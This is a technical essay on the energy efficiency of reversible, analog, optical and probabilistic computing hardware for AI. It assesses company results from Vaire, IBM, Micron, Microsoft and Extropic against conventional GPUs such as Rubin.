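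The result matters most when heat is the limit. Suppose N identical units each do f operations a second and each operation releases heat af, where a is a constant. The total heat is P = Naf², so

$$\text{total rate} = Nf = \sqrt{NP/a}$$

With a fixed heat budget, four times as many reversible units, each running at half speed, do twice the work. Extra units don't help an ordinary machine under the same limit, because its heat per operation doesn't fall when it runs slower.

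Earley applies this to a sphere of radius r. The heat leaves through the surface, which grows as r², but the units fill the volume, which grows as r³. The total rate of a reversible machine can therefore grow as r^2.5, against r² for an ordinary one. A machine has to be 100 times wider for this advantage to grow tenfold. In the thesis *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021), Earley notes that Frank had already found this scaling for adiabatic designs and shows that no design can beat it.

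AI looks like a good fit for reversible computing because its work divides easily among many processors. Quanta Magazine describes a future in which slower reversible chips are packed closely together because they need less cooling. But slower chips suit some AI work less well. A language model generates a reply one token at a time, so slower chips can mean slower replies. Using more chips also requires more memory for copies of the model and more links between chips, and a slower clock doesn't reduce the cost of either.

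### Ice River

Earley co-founded Vaire Computing in London in 2021, and Frank joined in 2024. The company's test chip, Ice River, has a resonator, an array of capacitors, a shift register and an adder on one piece of silicon. It runs at 500 megahertz and was made with a 22-nanometer process, several generations behind those used for current AI chips.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarizes an EE Times report, gives recovery factors of 1.77 for the capacitor array and 1.41 for the adder, equivalent to energy savings of 44% and 29%. (One of the article's headings misstates the first figure as "177 fold".) Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports a saving of around 30% in an August 2025 test.

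Vaire made these measurements itself, comparing the power lost when the resonator drove the circuits with the power lost when a standard driver switched them abruptly. Science News describes the baseline as a regular chip performing the same computation, which would be a harder test. A reversible adder normally has more transistors than a conventional one, so Vaire's comparison probably overstates the saving over a good conventional adder. Earley told Clarke, in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, that Vaire had kept the logic simple and unoptimized to concentrate on the resonator. The second chip was supposed to aim for competitive performance, power and area.

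Reports from before the August test gave a figure of 50%, which according to Clarke came from simulations that Vaire ran before the chip arrived. BeBeez's *Vaire Computing tapes out demo chip* (2025) adds that the figure covered only the resonator and left out significant energy overheads. Kahn (2025) wrote in May that nobody had independently verified Vaire's results, though the company was sending out test kits.

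I think the capacitor array is the more informative result because it contains no logic. Its factor of 1.77 means that the resonator and its wiring lose 56% of the energy on every cycle, even with no computing. Better reversible logic could therefore raise the adder's factor from 1.41 to at most 1.77, so Vaire's main task is to build a better resonator.

Science News also interviewed outside engineers. Erik DeBenedictis, though listed as a collaborator in Frank's 2023 slides, said that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University was excited by the result but expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream, because adiabatic circuits are slow and packing in more of them raises the cost.

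Vaire doesn't seem to have published a better result since. Its website lists press coverage up to September 2026 but no newer chip measurement, and in April 2026 Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* described Vaire's silicon as proof of concept. The company is aiming for 1 gigahertz, and FirstPrinciples gives 2027 or 2028 as the date for a first commercial chip. Arithmetic takes only about a fifth of a GPU's energy, so a 29% saving on arithmetic alone would cut the GPU's total by about 6%.

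### The 4,000-fold projection

Vaire's long-term goal is an AI processor nearly 4,000 times as efficient as conventional ones, according to eeNews Europe, and Earley has said that is 10 to 15 years away. That target is close to the gain Frank and Edwards calculated in 2023, before Frank joined the company. They modeled logic built with the transistors on the industry's roadmap to 2037 and found that adiabatic switching could cut the energy per logic node to 0.0986 aJ. That is about 5,000 times less than a conventional node used in 2022 and 2,400 times less than the roadmap's 240 aJ for 2037.

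Part of the 2,400-fold gain comes from lower voltage rather than reversibility. In the same model, conventional logic becomes 25 times more efficient at its best voltage, which is well below the roadmap's, leaving a factor of about 100 for adiabatic switching. If noise or mismatched transistors rule out such low voltages for conventional chips, it is fairer to compare both kinds of logic at 0.245 volts, where the adiabatic version is 405 times more efficient.

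These figures are for dies that dissipate 0.01 watts each. The adiabatic advantage shrinks as power rises, because conventional throughput grows in proportion to power, while adiabatic throughput grows only with the square root of power. At 0.0986 aJ per switch, 0.01 watts is enough for 1e17 switches a second. An H100 makes roughly 1.5e19 switches a second, by the estimate used earlier for its error rate, so one such die would do at most a few percent of an H100's work. Frank and Edwards call their results preliminary, and they left out the extra gates and wires of reversible designs, leakage through the transistors' gates and losses in the resonator.

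The resonator may be the hardest part. A recovery factor of 4,000 means losing 0.025% of the energy per cycle, while Ice River's adder lost 71%. Sandia's resonator had a quality factor of about 3,000 in simulations with a simple load. By the usual definition of quality factor, it would lose about 0.2% of its stored energy per cycle, which caps the recovery factor at around 480. Boing Boing (2025), quoting IEEE Spectrum, reports that Vaire plans a resonator with a microscopic moving part that would recover 99.97% of the energy. That would still be a recovery factor of about 3,300, before any losses in the logic.

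### Superconducting versions

Superconducting circuits have almost no resistance, so they suit adiabatic switching well. In one kind, the direction of a small current in a loop stores the bit, and a gradually changing supply moves the loop between one stable state and two. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* describes reversible circuits of this general type that ran near 4 kelvin and dissipated less than the thermodynamic threshold for erasure. The paper judges them no more practical than ordinary superconducting logic or refrigerated low-power CMOS, partly because they apparently didn't scale to large sizes.

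Refrigeration at 4.2 kelvin multiplies the energy use of superconducting circuits at least 70-fold, and in practice perhaps 350-fold. At 350-fold, a superconducting gate would have to dissipate less than about 0.7 aJ to beat the roadmap's 240 aJ. That is more than 10,000 times Landauer's limit at 4.2 kelvin, so cooling alone doesn't rule the technology out. Low density is probably a bigger problem, since an AI chip needs billions of devices and a lot of memory nearby.

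### What slowing down costs

A chip that runs at half speed has to run for twice as long, or the owner has to buy two. Suppose electricity is a fraction e of the cost of computing and hardware is the rest. If slowing down by a factor s multiplies the hardware cost by s and divides the electricity cost by s, the total cost relative to full speed is

$$\text{cost}(s) = (1-e)\,s + \frac{e}{s}$$

The minimum is at s = √(e/(1−e)). This is greater than 1 only if electricity is more than half of the total cost.

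| Electricity's share at full speed | Best slowdown | Total cost at that slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 100% |
| 50% | none | 100% |
| 75% | 1.7 times | 87% |
| 90% | 3 times | 60% |
| 99% | 10 times | 20% |

Electricity now makes up about a tenth of the total cost, so slowing down would lose money. At a 10% share, running at half speed costs 85% more than running at full speed. The formula also favors reversible chips by assuming that they cost no more than conventional ones at full speed. Ice River's clock is about a fifth as fast as Rubin's, and at the same 10% share, buying five times as much hardware to save 29% of the electricity would more than quadruple the total cost. A newer manufacturing process would narrow the gap in speed, but a reversible chip only makes sense today if it saves energy at close to normal speed.

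Cheaper hardware would change the answer by making electricity the larger part of the cost. Five years of electricity for an H100, including its share of the site, costs about $6,400, so the hardware would have to cost less than that, or about a fifth of the chip's 2023 price. Much of the price of an AI chip is the seller's profit, so competition alone could lower the price this far. Frank makes a similar argument about the long run. Once conventional chips stop becoming more efficient, cheaper hardware can't reduce the cost of an operation below the cost of its electricity, so electricity's share of the cost rises toward 100% as hardware gets cheaper.

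A shortage of power would also favor running reversible chips slowly, but only if it were severe. A developer limited to 100 megawatts could install four times as many reversible chips, run them at half speed and get twice the computation. A second site would also double the computation, with only twice the hardware. If electricity is 10% of the total cost, it would have to be worth nine times its price before any slowdown saved money, and 18 times before half speed was cheaper than full speed. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 90 cents and $1.80. Power from on-site gas turbines generally costs far less than either, so the trade would be worthwhile only for a developer who had no way to get more power before a deadline.

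Reversible computing is more promising where heat inside the chip limits performance. Frank and Edwards calculate that keeping power density constant on the roadmap to 2037 would force a 3.18-gigahertz processor down to 440 megahertz, because manufacturers will be able to pack in far more transistors than they can cool. A conventional chip would then have to slow down or leave much of its silicon idle. If heat allows only a quarter of the gates to run at full speed, an adiabatic chip could run all of them at half speed for the same heat and do twice the work, and the owner would have paid for those gates anyway. The gain would be largest in chips with many stacked layers of logic, where heat is hardest to remove, and Vaire's white paper presents stacking as the main reason to accept a lower clock speed.

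## Analog computing

Analog circuits save energy by doing more arithmetic with each signal than digital circuits do. An analog circuit represents a number by the size of a physical quantity, such as a voltage, a current or the brightness of a light beam, and the physics of the circuit does the adding and multiplying. Ho and colleagues' ceiling for CMOS doesn't cover analog machines, so an analog chip could in principle exceed it. In laboratories, small analog arrays have done arithmetic far more efficiently than digital circuits, but the analog chips that have run whole neural networks are at best about as efficient as Rubin.

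### Multiplying with conductances

By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor equals the voltage across it times its conductance, which is the inverse of its resistance. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that flow into the same wire add up. A grid of resistors can therefore multiply a matrix by a vector. Each crossing of a row wire and a column wire has a resistor whose conductance G stores one of the model's parameters, or weights. The circuit applies the inputs to the rows as voltages V, and the current leaving column j is

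$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i$$

If a column has conductances of 2 and 5 microsiemens and the inputs are 0.3 and 0.1 volts, its current is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 microamperes. All the columns work at once, so a grid of 512 by 512 resistors does 262,144 multiplications and about as many additions in one step. A conductance can't be negative, so designers usually store each weight as the difference between two conductances.

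The main attraction of analog computing is that the weights never move. With a 512-by-512 grid of weights, the chip has to move only 512 inputs and 512 outputs for each matrix-vector product. A GPU uses about 20 picojoules to read a 4-bit number from its memory stacks, roughly 300 times what Rubin uses for an FP4 operation. *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference* (Murmann, 2021) found that even the small memories next to the arithmetic units use enough energy to make it hard to get a digital unit below about 150 to 200 femtojoules (fJ) for an 8-bit multiplication and addition.

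The resistors also produce heat. Applying half a volt across a 10,000-ohm resistor for 10 nanoseconds, a typical reading time, dissipates 250 fJ, which would cancel the whole advantage. Designers therefore want much higher resistances, but these are harder to make uniform.

### The energy cost of precision

Thermal noise on a wire of capacitance C, with its average squared voltage of kT/C, limits how precisely the wire's voltage can represent a number. A sine wave that swings across the full supply voltage V has an average squared voltage of V²/8. The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, is the second divided by the first, or CV²/8kT. Charging the wire takes CV² of energy, so the minimum energy is

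$$E = 8kT \times \text{SNR}$$

Murmann (2012), in *Energy Limits in A/D Converters*, credits this limit to Hosticka and Vittoz. A signal accurate to N bits needs a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.5 × 4^N, so each extra bit quadruples the energy required. By contrast, the energy of digital multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so going from 8 bits to 9 raises it by only about a quarter.

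| Precision | Minimum for an analog signal | Digital multiplication and addition at the CMOS ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1.3e-17 J | 4.3e-16 J |
| 8 bits | 3.3e-15 J | 1.7e-15 J |
| 16 bits | 2.1e-10 J | 6.8e-15 J |

At 4 bits the analog minimum is about 30 times lower than the digital minimum, and at 16 bits it is about 30,000 times higher. The two are equal between 7 and 8 bits. The crossover in practice is similar because real circuits of both kinds are far above their limits. Murmann's 2021 analysis puts it at 6 to 7 bits, and *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) treats analog arrays as viable up to about 8 bits.

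Landauer's limit is much lower than either figure. Erasing a 4-bit number takes at least 1.1e-20 joules, about a thousandth of the analog minimum. *Landauer Bound for Analog Computing Systems* (2016) points out that infinite precision would take infinite energy, so an analog machine can't avoid thermodynamic limits by storing unlimited information in one voltage.

Analog hardware therefore suits tasks that tolerate errors. Vittoz (1994), in *Analog VLSI Signal Processing*, recommended it for machine perception and questioned the need for 16-bit data to recognize a human face. Neural networks tolerate errors fairly well, since many run at 4 bits with little loss. A designer who needs more precision can split a number across several analog signals, as *The Norton Theorem for Quantum Circuits and Systems* (2026) describes. Three 4-bit signals that pass carries to one another need at least 3.8e-17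 joules, while a single 12-bit signal needs 8e-13.

### Converting back to bits

Analog chips usually turn each column's current into a digital number before the next step. The circuit that does this is an analog-to-digital converter, or ADC, and it often uses more energy than the array. Murmann's 2021 paper models the energy per multiplication and addition in a column of N rows as

$$E = \frac{E_{ADC}}{N} + E_{cells}, \qquad E_{ADC} = 100\,\text{fJ} \times b + 0.001\,\text{fJ} \times 4^{b}$$

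where b is the converter's resolution in bits. The first part of the ADC's energy is the overhead of each step of the conversion. The second part comes from thermal noise, and is about 20 times the theoretical minimum.

The converter needs a finer resolution than the inputs. When a column averages many independent products, the results bunch together and cover only about 1/√N of the available voltage range. In a 256-row column they cover about a sixteenth of it, so the converter needs 4 extra bits to tell them apart. The table works through that column, using Murmann's assumptions for a 28-nanometer process:

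| | 4-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Converter resolution | 8 bits | 12 bits |
| Energy of one conversion | 870 fJ | 18,000 fJ |
| Share per multiplication and addition | 3.4 fJ | 70 fJ |
| Energy in the array's cells | 2.7 fJ | 11 fJ |
| Total | 6.1 fJ | 81 fJ |

Even a 4-bit conversion takes 400 fJ, so an analog multiplier that handled one pair of numbers at a time would use more energy than a digital one. Sharing the conversion across 256 rows makes the 4-bit array very efficient, and a column of 1,152 rows reduces the total to 3.8 fJ.

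Longer columns hardly reduce the energy per multiplication at 8 bits. Quadrupling the number of rows spreads each conversion over four times as many products, but it also requires one more bit of converter resolution, which quadruples the noise part of the energy. The noise part therefore stays at 66 fJ per multiplication at any column length. For the same reason, *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) argues that removing even one bit of converter resolution can matter for the whole chip.

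### Multiplying with light

Light can do the same calculations. A beam whose brightness represents an input passes through a pixel whose transparency represents a weight, and the brightness that comes out represents their product. A lens then focuses many such beams onto one detector, which adds them.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication*, built an analog optical computer from an Android phone's screen, a liquid-crystal modulator and a sensitive detector. It could multiply 505,521 pairs of numbers and add the products in one pass. With an average of 0.001 detected photons per multiplication, the sum was still right to within about 6%, equivalent to 4 bits. So few photons are enough because the detector measures only the sum. It detects about 500 photons in total, and the randomness of their arrival causes an error of around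 1/√500, or 4%.

A green photon carries 3.8e-19 joules, so 0.001 photons is 3.8e-22 joules, about an eighth of Landauer's limit for one bit. This doesn't break the limit because the limit applies to erasing information, and a beam passing through a pixel erases nothing. The weight stays in the pixel. The machine has to erase only the final answer, a 4-bit number, which takes at least 1.1e-20 joules. The light for the whole sum carried 1.9e-16 joules, more than 10,000 times as much. The limit does apply to a conventional 4-bit multiplier with about 64 gates, which needs at least 1.8e-19 joules at one erasure per gate.

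Real networks need more light per multiplication than the half-million-element sums. Wang and colleagues tested a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, with at most 784 inputs per layer, on 130 images. It was about 99% accurate with 3.2 photons per multiplication and about 90% accurate with 0.64.

These figures count only the light that reached the detector. The team got down to less than one photon per multiplication by dimming the beam with filters, which wastes most of the light. A complete system also has to power the light source, set the modulators, amplify the detector's signal and convert it to bits. Wang and colleagues estimate that a well-designed system could do all of this for 1e-16 joules per multiplication, about a quarter of the energy at the CMOS ceiling for 4-bit numbers. The converters make this projection hard to meet. At 400 fJ per 4-bit conversion, each conversion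 would have to cover more than 4,000 multiplications to leave any energy for the other components.

### Measured chips

The best laboratory figures are for single arrays. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) cites an analog chip that reached 1.28e14 operations per joule, adjusted to 8-bit precision, against 5e12 for digital 8-bit arithmetic made with a similar 28-nanometer process at the same voltage. This 26-fold advantage leaves out most of what a complete machine needs.

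*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest chip that has run a whole network. IBM and Micron bonded a logic chip to a wafer of flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives, and stored weights as 16 levels of conductance in 48 stacked layers. The logic chip sends each 8-bit input as a series of pulses, and its converters count how many times a column's current fills a capacitor. Keeping the charge left in the capacitor between pulses, which would normally be lost, made the results noticeably more accurate.

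The table compares this chip with two that IBM published in 2023. The IBM chips store weights in phase-change memory, whose conductance depends on how much of the material is crystalline. Narayanan and colleagues count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, as Epoch AI does.

| Chip | Weights | Operations per joule | Test | Accuracy lost against software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM phase-change (2023) | 8.5 million | 2.0e13 | Speech transcription | 0.9 points |
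| IBM phase-change, 64 cores (2023) | 4 million | 9.8e12 | Sorting images into 10 classes | 0.86 points |
| IBM and Micron flash (2026) | 24 million | 4.2e12 | Sorting images into 10 classes | 0.43 points |
| Same flash chip | 24 million | 4.2e12 | Sorting images into 100 classes | 3.23 points |

The efficiencies are for the analog arrays and their converters, with 8-bit inputs and weights equivalent to about 3 bits. In the flash test, software ran the rest of the network. Rubin reaches 1.5e13 to 1.9e13 operations per joule at FP4, counting its memory's energy use. The best of these chips roughly matches that, and the flash chip is about a quarter as efficient. Rubin benefits from a much newer manufacturing process, and Narayanan and colleagues expect a purpose-built logic chip to improve their design's density considerably. Still, the measurements don't show an advantage over the digital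 chips that AI companies can buy.

The flash chip's main advance is capacity. It fits 4.8 million weights in a square millimeter, while the phase-change chips fit 66,000 or fewer. Storing all 501 billion parameters of Reflection AI's Beam would take 7 or 8 square meters of the denser phase-change chip but only about 0.1 square meters of flash, which is well over 100 chips the size of a large GPU. This makes it conceivable to run a large language model on analog hardware.

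Microsoft's analog optical computer, published in *Nature* in 2025, uses light for matrix multiplication and analog electronics for the nonlinear steps. The signal circulates until it settles, so the machine doesn't have to convert it to bits at every step. Microsoft projects about 5e14 8-bit operations per joule for a scaled-up version, 50 to 65 times Rubin's figure. The machine it has built holds 256 weights and handles small tasks such as classifying simple images. In *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025), the Microsoft team says it is not a general-purpose computer, though the same hardware can also solve optimization problems.

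None of these tests ran a language model close to frontier size. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites the closest one, a demonstration of the small language model ALBERT on a 14-nanometer analog chip.

### Gains for the whole system

The energy savings from an analog array shrink once the rest of the machine is included. *Mixed-Signal Interfaces and Compute Fabrics for tinyML Systems* (Murmann, 2025) compares two chips with similar designs that run the same kind of image classifier with 1-bit numbers, one adding with analog circuits and the other with digital ones. The analog chip cut the energy of the arithmetic array 12.9-fold but the energy of the whole chip only 3.8-fold, from 14.4 to 3.8 microjoules per image, because the array used only about three quarters of the digital chip's energy. In a large GPU, where arithmetic takes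 only about a fifth of the energy, an analog design has to cut data movement as well to save much energy.

Murmann also explains in his slides why his group's next chip is fully digital. Analog arrays are efficient only for large matrix products of a fixed shape, and modern compact networks have many small ones. These networks also need several bits of precision, which reduces the analog advantage. A digital chip with 8-bit arithmetic could reach the same accuracy with a smaller model. In 2021 he thought analog could have a 5- to 10-fold advantage in realistic conditions, but only if designers got every part of the system right.

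Digital chips can also keep the weights in place. The most efficient chip in Narayanan and colleagues' comparison is a 2026 design that adds digitally inside its memory and reaches 6.3e13 operations per joule with 8-bit inputs and weights. But it holds only 128,000 weights, and the figure excludes the energy for loading new ones.

According to Splitting Infinity's skeptical blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, most analog computing companies have failed or switched to digital logic, and optical computing start-ups have turned to making data links for ordinary data centers.

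### Drift, variation and fixed weights

No two analog devices are exactly alike, so the weights on a chip differ slightly from the intended ones, and they can drift over time. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez et al., 2026) explains that a company can't train a network once and copy it to every chip. It has to adjust the network to each chip and recalibrate it periodically. This could be expensive for a model that runs on thousands of chips.

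The usual remedy is noise-aware training, which adds random errors during training so that the network learns to tolerate them. This works well for small networks, but retraining a large language model for every type of chip would be expensive. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) proposes adapting a finished model by training only a small number of parameters, and *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* aims to avoid retraining altogether. Better devices would also help. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (Syed, Coccia and colleagues, 2026) describes a phase-change cell with steadier conductance and a precision approaching 6 bits.

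Keeping analog noise low enough for a neural network still takes energy. *Analog/Mixed-Signal Hardware Error Modeling*, a 2019 NVIDIA paper, predicted that analog hardware would need at least 300 fJ per multiplication and addition to keep the accuracy loss below 0.4% on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Rubin uses less, at 210 to 260 fJ for FP8, including its memory and wiring. The 300 fJ estimate assumes that converters dominate the energy, so designs that need fewer or coarser conversions could do better.

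Language models are harder to run on analog arrays because they use floating-point formats, in which a few numbers are far larger than the rest. An array adds all its products on one scale, so it has to cover the largest numbers and still resolve the smallest. Rojkov and colleagues propose scaling each product separately, with digital circuits keeping track of the scales. In their model, this reduces the resolution the converter needs by at least 1.5 bits, and by more than 6 bits for the difficult number distributions found in language models. They haven't yet built a chip to test it.

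Analog arrays also suit only weights that rarely change, because programming the devices is slow, uses a lot of energy and gradually wears them out. In a language model, the attention step, which relates each token to the earlier ones, multiplies two sets of freshly calculated numbers, so neither can be stored in the array. Hybrid designs therefore run attention on digital chips and use analog arrays for the layers with fixed weights, as Narayanan and colleagues envision.

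Training is harder still, because it changes the weights at every step. Murmann says it generally needs at least 8-bit floating-point numbers, which is about where analog loses its advantage. The backward pass also needs circuits that closely match the forward ones, and small mismatches cause errors in the weight updates. One alternative, equilibrium propagation, lets an analog network settle twice, once freely and once with its outputs nudged toward the right answer. Each weight then changes according to the difference between the voltages across its device in the two states, so device imperfections matter much less. But this requires a network that settles into a minimum-energy state, which today's language models don't do.

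## Probabilistic and thermodynamic computing

Digital and analog chips both spend energy keeping thermal noise from changing their answers. A probabilistic computer uses the noise to generate the random numbers that some AI programs need. In 2025 Extropic, a start-up in Massachusetts, projected that such a machine could produce simple images with about 10,000 times less energy than a 2020 GPU. The company's newer circuit figures reduce that advantage to between 300 and 1,200 times, and the advantage over NVIDIA's Rubin could be around ten times. These are all projections, because Extropic has so far built only small test chips.

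### P-bits and Gibbs sampling

A probabilistic bit, or p-bit, is a circuit that flips randomly between two values, here +1 and −1, with a probability that its input controls. For an input x, the chance of +1 is

$$P(+1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

A p-bit with an input of 0 has a 50% chance of outputting 1. An input of 1 raises the chance to 88%, and an input of −1 lowers it to 12%. In a network of p-bits, each p-bit's input is a weighted sum of its neighbors' current values plus a fixed bias.

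A network like this draws samples from an energy-based model. The model gives every combination of values s an energy E, and combinations with lower energy are more likely:

$$P(s) \propto e^{-E(s)}, \qquad E(s) = -\sum_{pairs} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j - \sum_i h_i s_i$$

J is the weight between two p-bits and h is a bias. The energy is a number in the model, unrelated to the joules the machine uses. Training adjusts the weights until combinations that resemble the training data, such as the pixels of a realistic image, have low energy.

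Suppose three p-bits A, B and C form a chain, with a weight of 1 between A and B and between B and C, and no biases. The eight possible combinations fall into three groups:

| Values | Energy | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| All three the same (2 combinations) | −2 | 38.8% |
| One end differs from the other two (4) | 0 | 5.2% |
| B differs from both ends (2) | +2 | 0.7% |

Listing every combination is impossible for a real model, since 1,000 p-bits have about 1e301 of them. Gibbs sampling avoids the list by repeatedly updating each p-bit using only its neighbors' values. If A and C are +1 and B is −1, B's input is 2, so it has a 98% chance of turning to +1. A's input is B's value, so A then has an 88% chance of staying at +1, as does C. After enough rounds, the network visits each combination with about the probability listed in the table.

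A and C have no direct connection, so the machine can update them at the same time and then update B. Extropic's chips do the same on a grid colored like a chessboard, updating all the black squares together and then all the white ones. One pass over both colors is one iteration.

### Mixing time

The mixing time is the number of iterations a network needs before its values no longer depend on where it started. The better a model captures its data, the longer this tends to be. In the three-bit chain, a larger weight expresses the rule "all three agree" more strictly, but it also makes the chain get stuck on one of the two answers:

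| Weight | How often all three agree | Average iterations before B changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.6% | 8 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 400 |
| 6 | 99.999% | 160,000 |

Image models have the same problem. A model that has learned both airplanes and dogs gives low energy to each and high energy to nearly everything in between, so a sampler that starts on an airplane almost never reaches a dog. Extropic's main paper, *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025), calls this the mixing–expressivity tradeoff. Getting stuck also harms training, which adjusts the weights by comparing the data with samples from the model, because samples from a stuck network push the weights the wrong way. In the paper's simulations, the image quality of a single large energy-based model improved during training, leveled off and then got worse.

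### Denoising in steps

Diffusion models, the ordinary kind of image generator, avoid the problem by splitting the work into steps. During training, a program adds noise to real images until only noise is left, and the model learns to remove it a little at a time. Jelinčič and colleagues split the work across a chain of energy-based models, which they call a denoising thermodynamic model (DTM). Each model in the chain links every data bit to its value in the previous, noisier version of the image.

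The tie makes sampling fast. Without it, the three-bit chain with a weight of 3 would normally take about 400 iterations to leave a state where all three bits are −1. Now each bit also has a tie of strength 3 to its value at the end of the previous step, when all three were +1. The input to A is −3 from B plus 3 from the tie, or 0, so A is equally likely to become +1 or −1, and the same is true of C. The chain therefore has a 75% chance of leaving the wrong answer in its first iteration, and if either A or C becomes +1, B almost certainly follows. The choice between the two answers is still random, but it happens in the earlier steps, when the noise is heavier and the rules are looser.

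Each model in the simulated chain was a grid of 4,900 p-bits, each connected to 12 neighbors. The data occupied 834 of them, and the rest were hidden p-bits that helped link pixels with no direct connection. The hidden p-bits could still become stuck as training went on, so the team added a penalty that grew automatically when successive samples were too similar. Every step of the finished chain mixed within tens of iterations.

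### Where the 10,000 comes from

Jelinčič and colleagues built and measured only one part of the proposed machine, the circuit that produces random bits. It used about 350 aJ per bit, roughly 120,000 times Landauer's limit, and took about 100 nanoseconds to produce each independent bit. They used a physical model to calculate the energy for the rest, such as the wires and the circuit that adds up the neighbors' inputs, and simulated the image generator on GPUs. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use*, a news article on the paper's later publication in *npj Unconventional Computing*, also reports that only the random-bit circuit physically exists.

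The energy per image is the number of updates times the energy per update. An eight-step chain with 250 iterations per step and 4,900 updates per iteration makes 9.8 million updates. At about 1.3 fJ each, they use about 13 nanojoules (nJ).

The test used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with every pixel reduced to black or white. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. DTMs typically scored about 28. The closest GPU model in the paper is a small variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that turns random numbers into an image in one pass. It scored 27.4 and used 150 microjoules (µJ) per image on an NVIDIA A100, or 40 µJ if the chip had run at its rated efficiency.

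A year later, Extropic's engineers revised the p-bit side of the comparison in *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (Amico, Jelinčič et al., 2026). Detailed circuit simulations of the company's next chip gave 7.09 fJ per update. With the energy for moving data on and off the chip included, the same image generator would need 15.6 nJ per step instead of 1.6 nJ, or 125 nJ for eight steps. These figures still assume a better data interface than the chip has.

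The GPU side also needs revising, because the paper's figure for the A100's rated efficiency, 4.9e10 FLOP/J, is for FP32, a format that image generators of this kind rarely need. At that efficiency, 40 µJ is enough for about 2 million operations. The table shows how many times less energy the p-bit machine would use than various GPUs doing those 2 million operations.

| GPU | Energy per image | Advantage at 13 nJ | Advantage at 125 nJ |
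|---|---|---|---|
| A100, FP32, measured | 150 µJ | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| A100, FP32, rated | 40 µJ | 3,100 | 320 |
| Rubin, FP16, rated | 0.9 to 1.1 µJ | 70 to 90 | 7 to 9 |
| Rubin, FP8, rated | 0.20 to 0.26 µJ | 16 to 20 | 1.6 to 2 |

The Rubin rows somewhat overstate the GPU's efficiency because they assume the chip runs at its rated speed and the VAE works as well with fewer bits. In the measurement, the A100 used almost four times its rated energy. If Rubin did too, the advantage over it at 125 nJ would be about 30 times at FP16 and 7 times at FP8. Rubin also benefits from a much more advanced manufacturing process than the mature ones Extropic uses.

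The quality at which they match is also fairly low. A larger VAE in the same paper scored 17.9, using 2.5 millijoules (mJ) per image. The DTMs improved with more steps and connections, but adding hidden p-bits without more connections could make them worse.

### Color photographs

Jelinčič and colleagues paired a DTM with a conventional neural network to generate images like those in CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. The network learned to translate photographs into strings of bits and back, and the DTM learned to generate new strings. Generating an image used the DTM's 8 million parameters and 65,000 more in the part of the network that turned bits into pictures. A purely conventional generator needed about 500,000 parameters to reach the same quality.

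The conventional part is therefore nearly eight times smaller, which the paper rounds to ten. If energy use scales with the size of the conventional network, even a DTM that used no energy would make the system only about eight times as efficient. Output quality was also poor, with an FID of about 60, while good GPU generators score below 5 on this test. The team calls the system a naive first attempt and suggests training the two parts together.

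### Z1 and the cost of an update

Extropic's first chip, X0, had only a handful of probabilistic circuits, and the company shipped dozens of desktop kits built around it. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) announced the first large chip, Z1, with these specifications:

- 269,568 p-bits, each connected to 16 neighbors
- a sampling rate above 50 megahertz
- less than 1 watt of power
- less than 12 millimeters on a side

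Extropic has sent the finished design to a manufacturer and plans early access for customers in 2027. It also plans cards with 16 chips each and a cluster with more than a billion p-bits.

To update a p-bit, the chip adds up 16 inputs. Each addition is simpler than a FLOP because a neighbor's value is only +1 or −1, so the circuit only adds or subtracts a stored weight. If every p-bit updates in every cycle, the chip does 269,568 × 16 × 50 million, or about 2.2e14, additions a second. At 1 watt, that is 2.2e14 additions per joule, a little over ten times Rubin's FP4 figure.

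But 1 watt is an upper limit. At 7.09 fJ per update, updating the whole chip would take about 0.1 watts, and the chip would do 2.3e15 additions per joule, 120 to 150 times Rubin's FP4 figure. That is still about half of Epoch AI's central estimate for the CMOS ceiling at FP4. Z1 would reach this efficiency with ordinary transistors on an older process by doing its additions with analog currents next to the stored weights.

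The chip's tenfold edge per operation explains only part of its 10,000-fold advantage, and the operation counts suggest that a better algorithm doesn't explain the rest. The DTM needs 9.8 million updates per image with 12 inputs each, or about 120 million additions, some 60 times as many operations as the VAE. By the paper's estimate, simulating the DTM on a GPU would take around 100 µJ per image, no better than the VAE. The large ratio comes from comparing very low-energy additions with FP32 operations on an A100, which use 300 to 400 times as much energy as Rubin's FP4 operations. It isn't obvious how a law that counts operations should treat such additions.

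Moving data on and off Z1 takes far more energy than updating p-bits. Reading one p-bit takes 1.7 picojoules, as much as 240 updates, and writing a p-bit's weights takes 154 picojoules, as much as 22,000. If the image generator had to load new weights before each step, it would use almost 50 times as much energy. It could keep its weights in place because all eight steps fit on one Z1, but a model too big for the available chips would lose most of the advantage. Amico and colleagues point out that the advantage grows when the chip does more updates between reads and writes.

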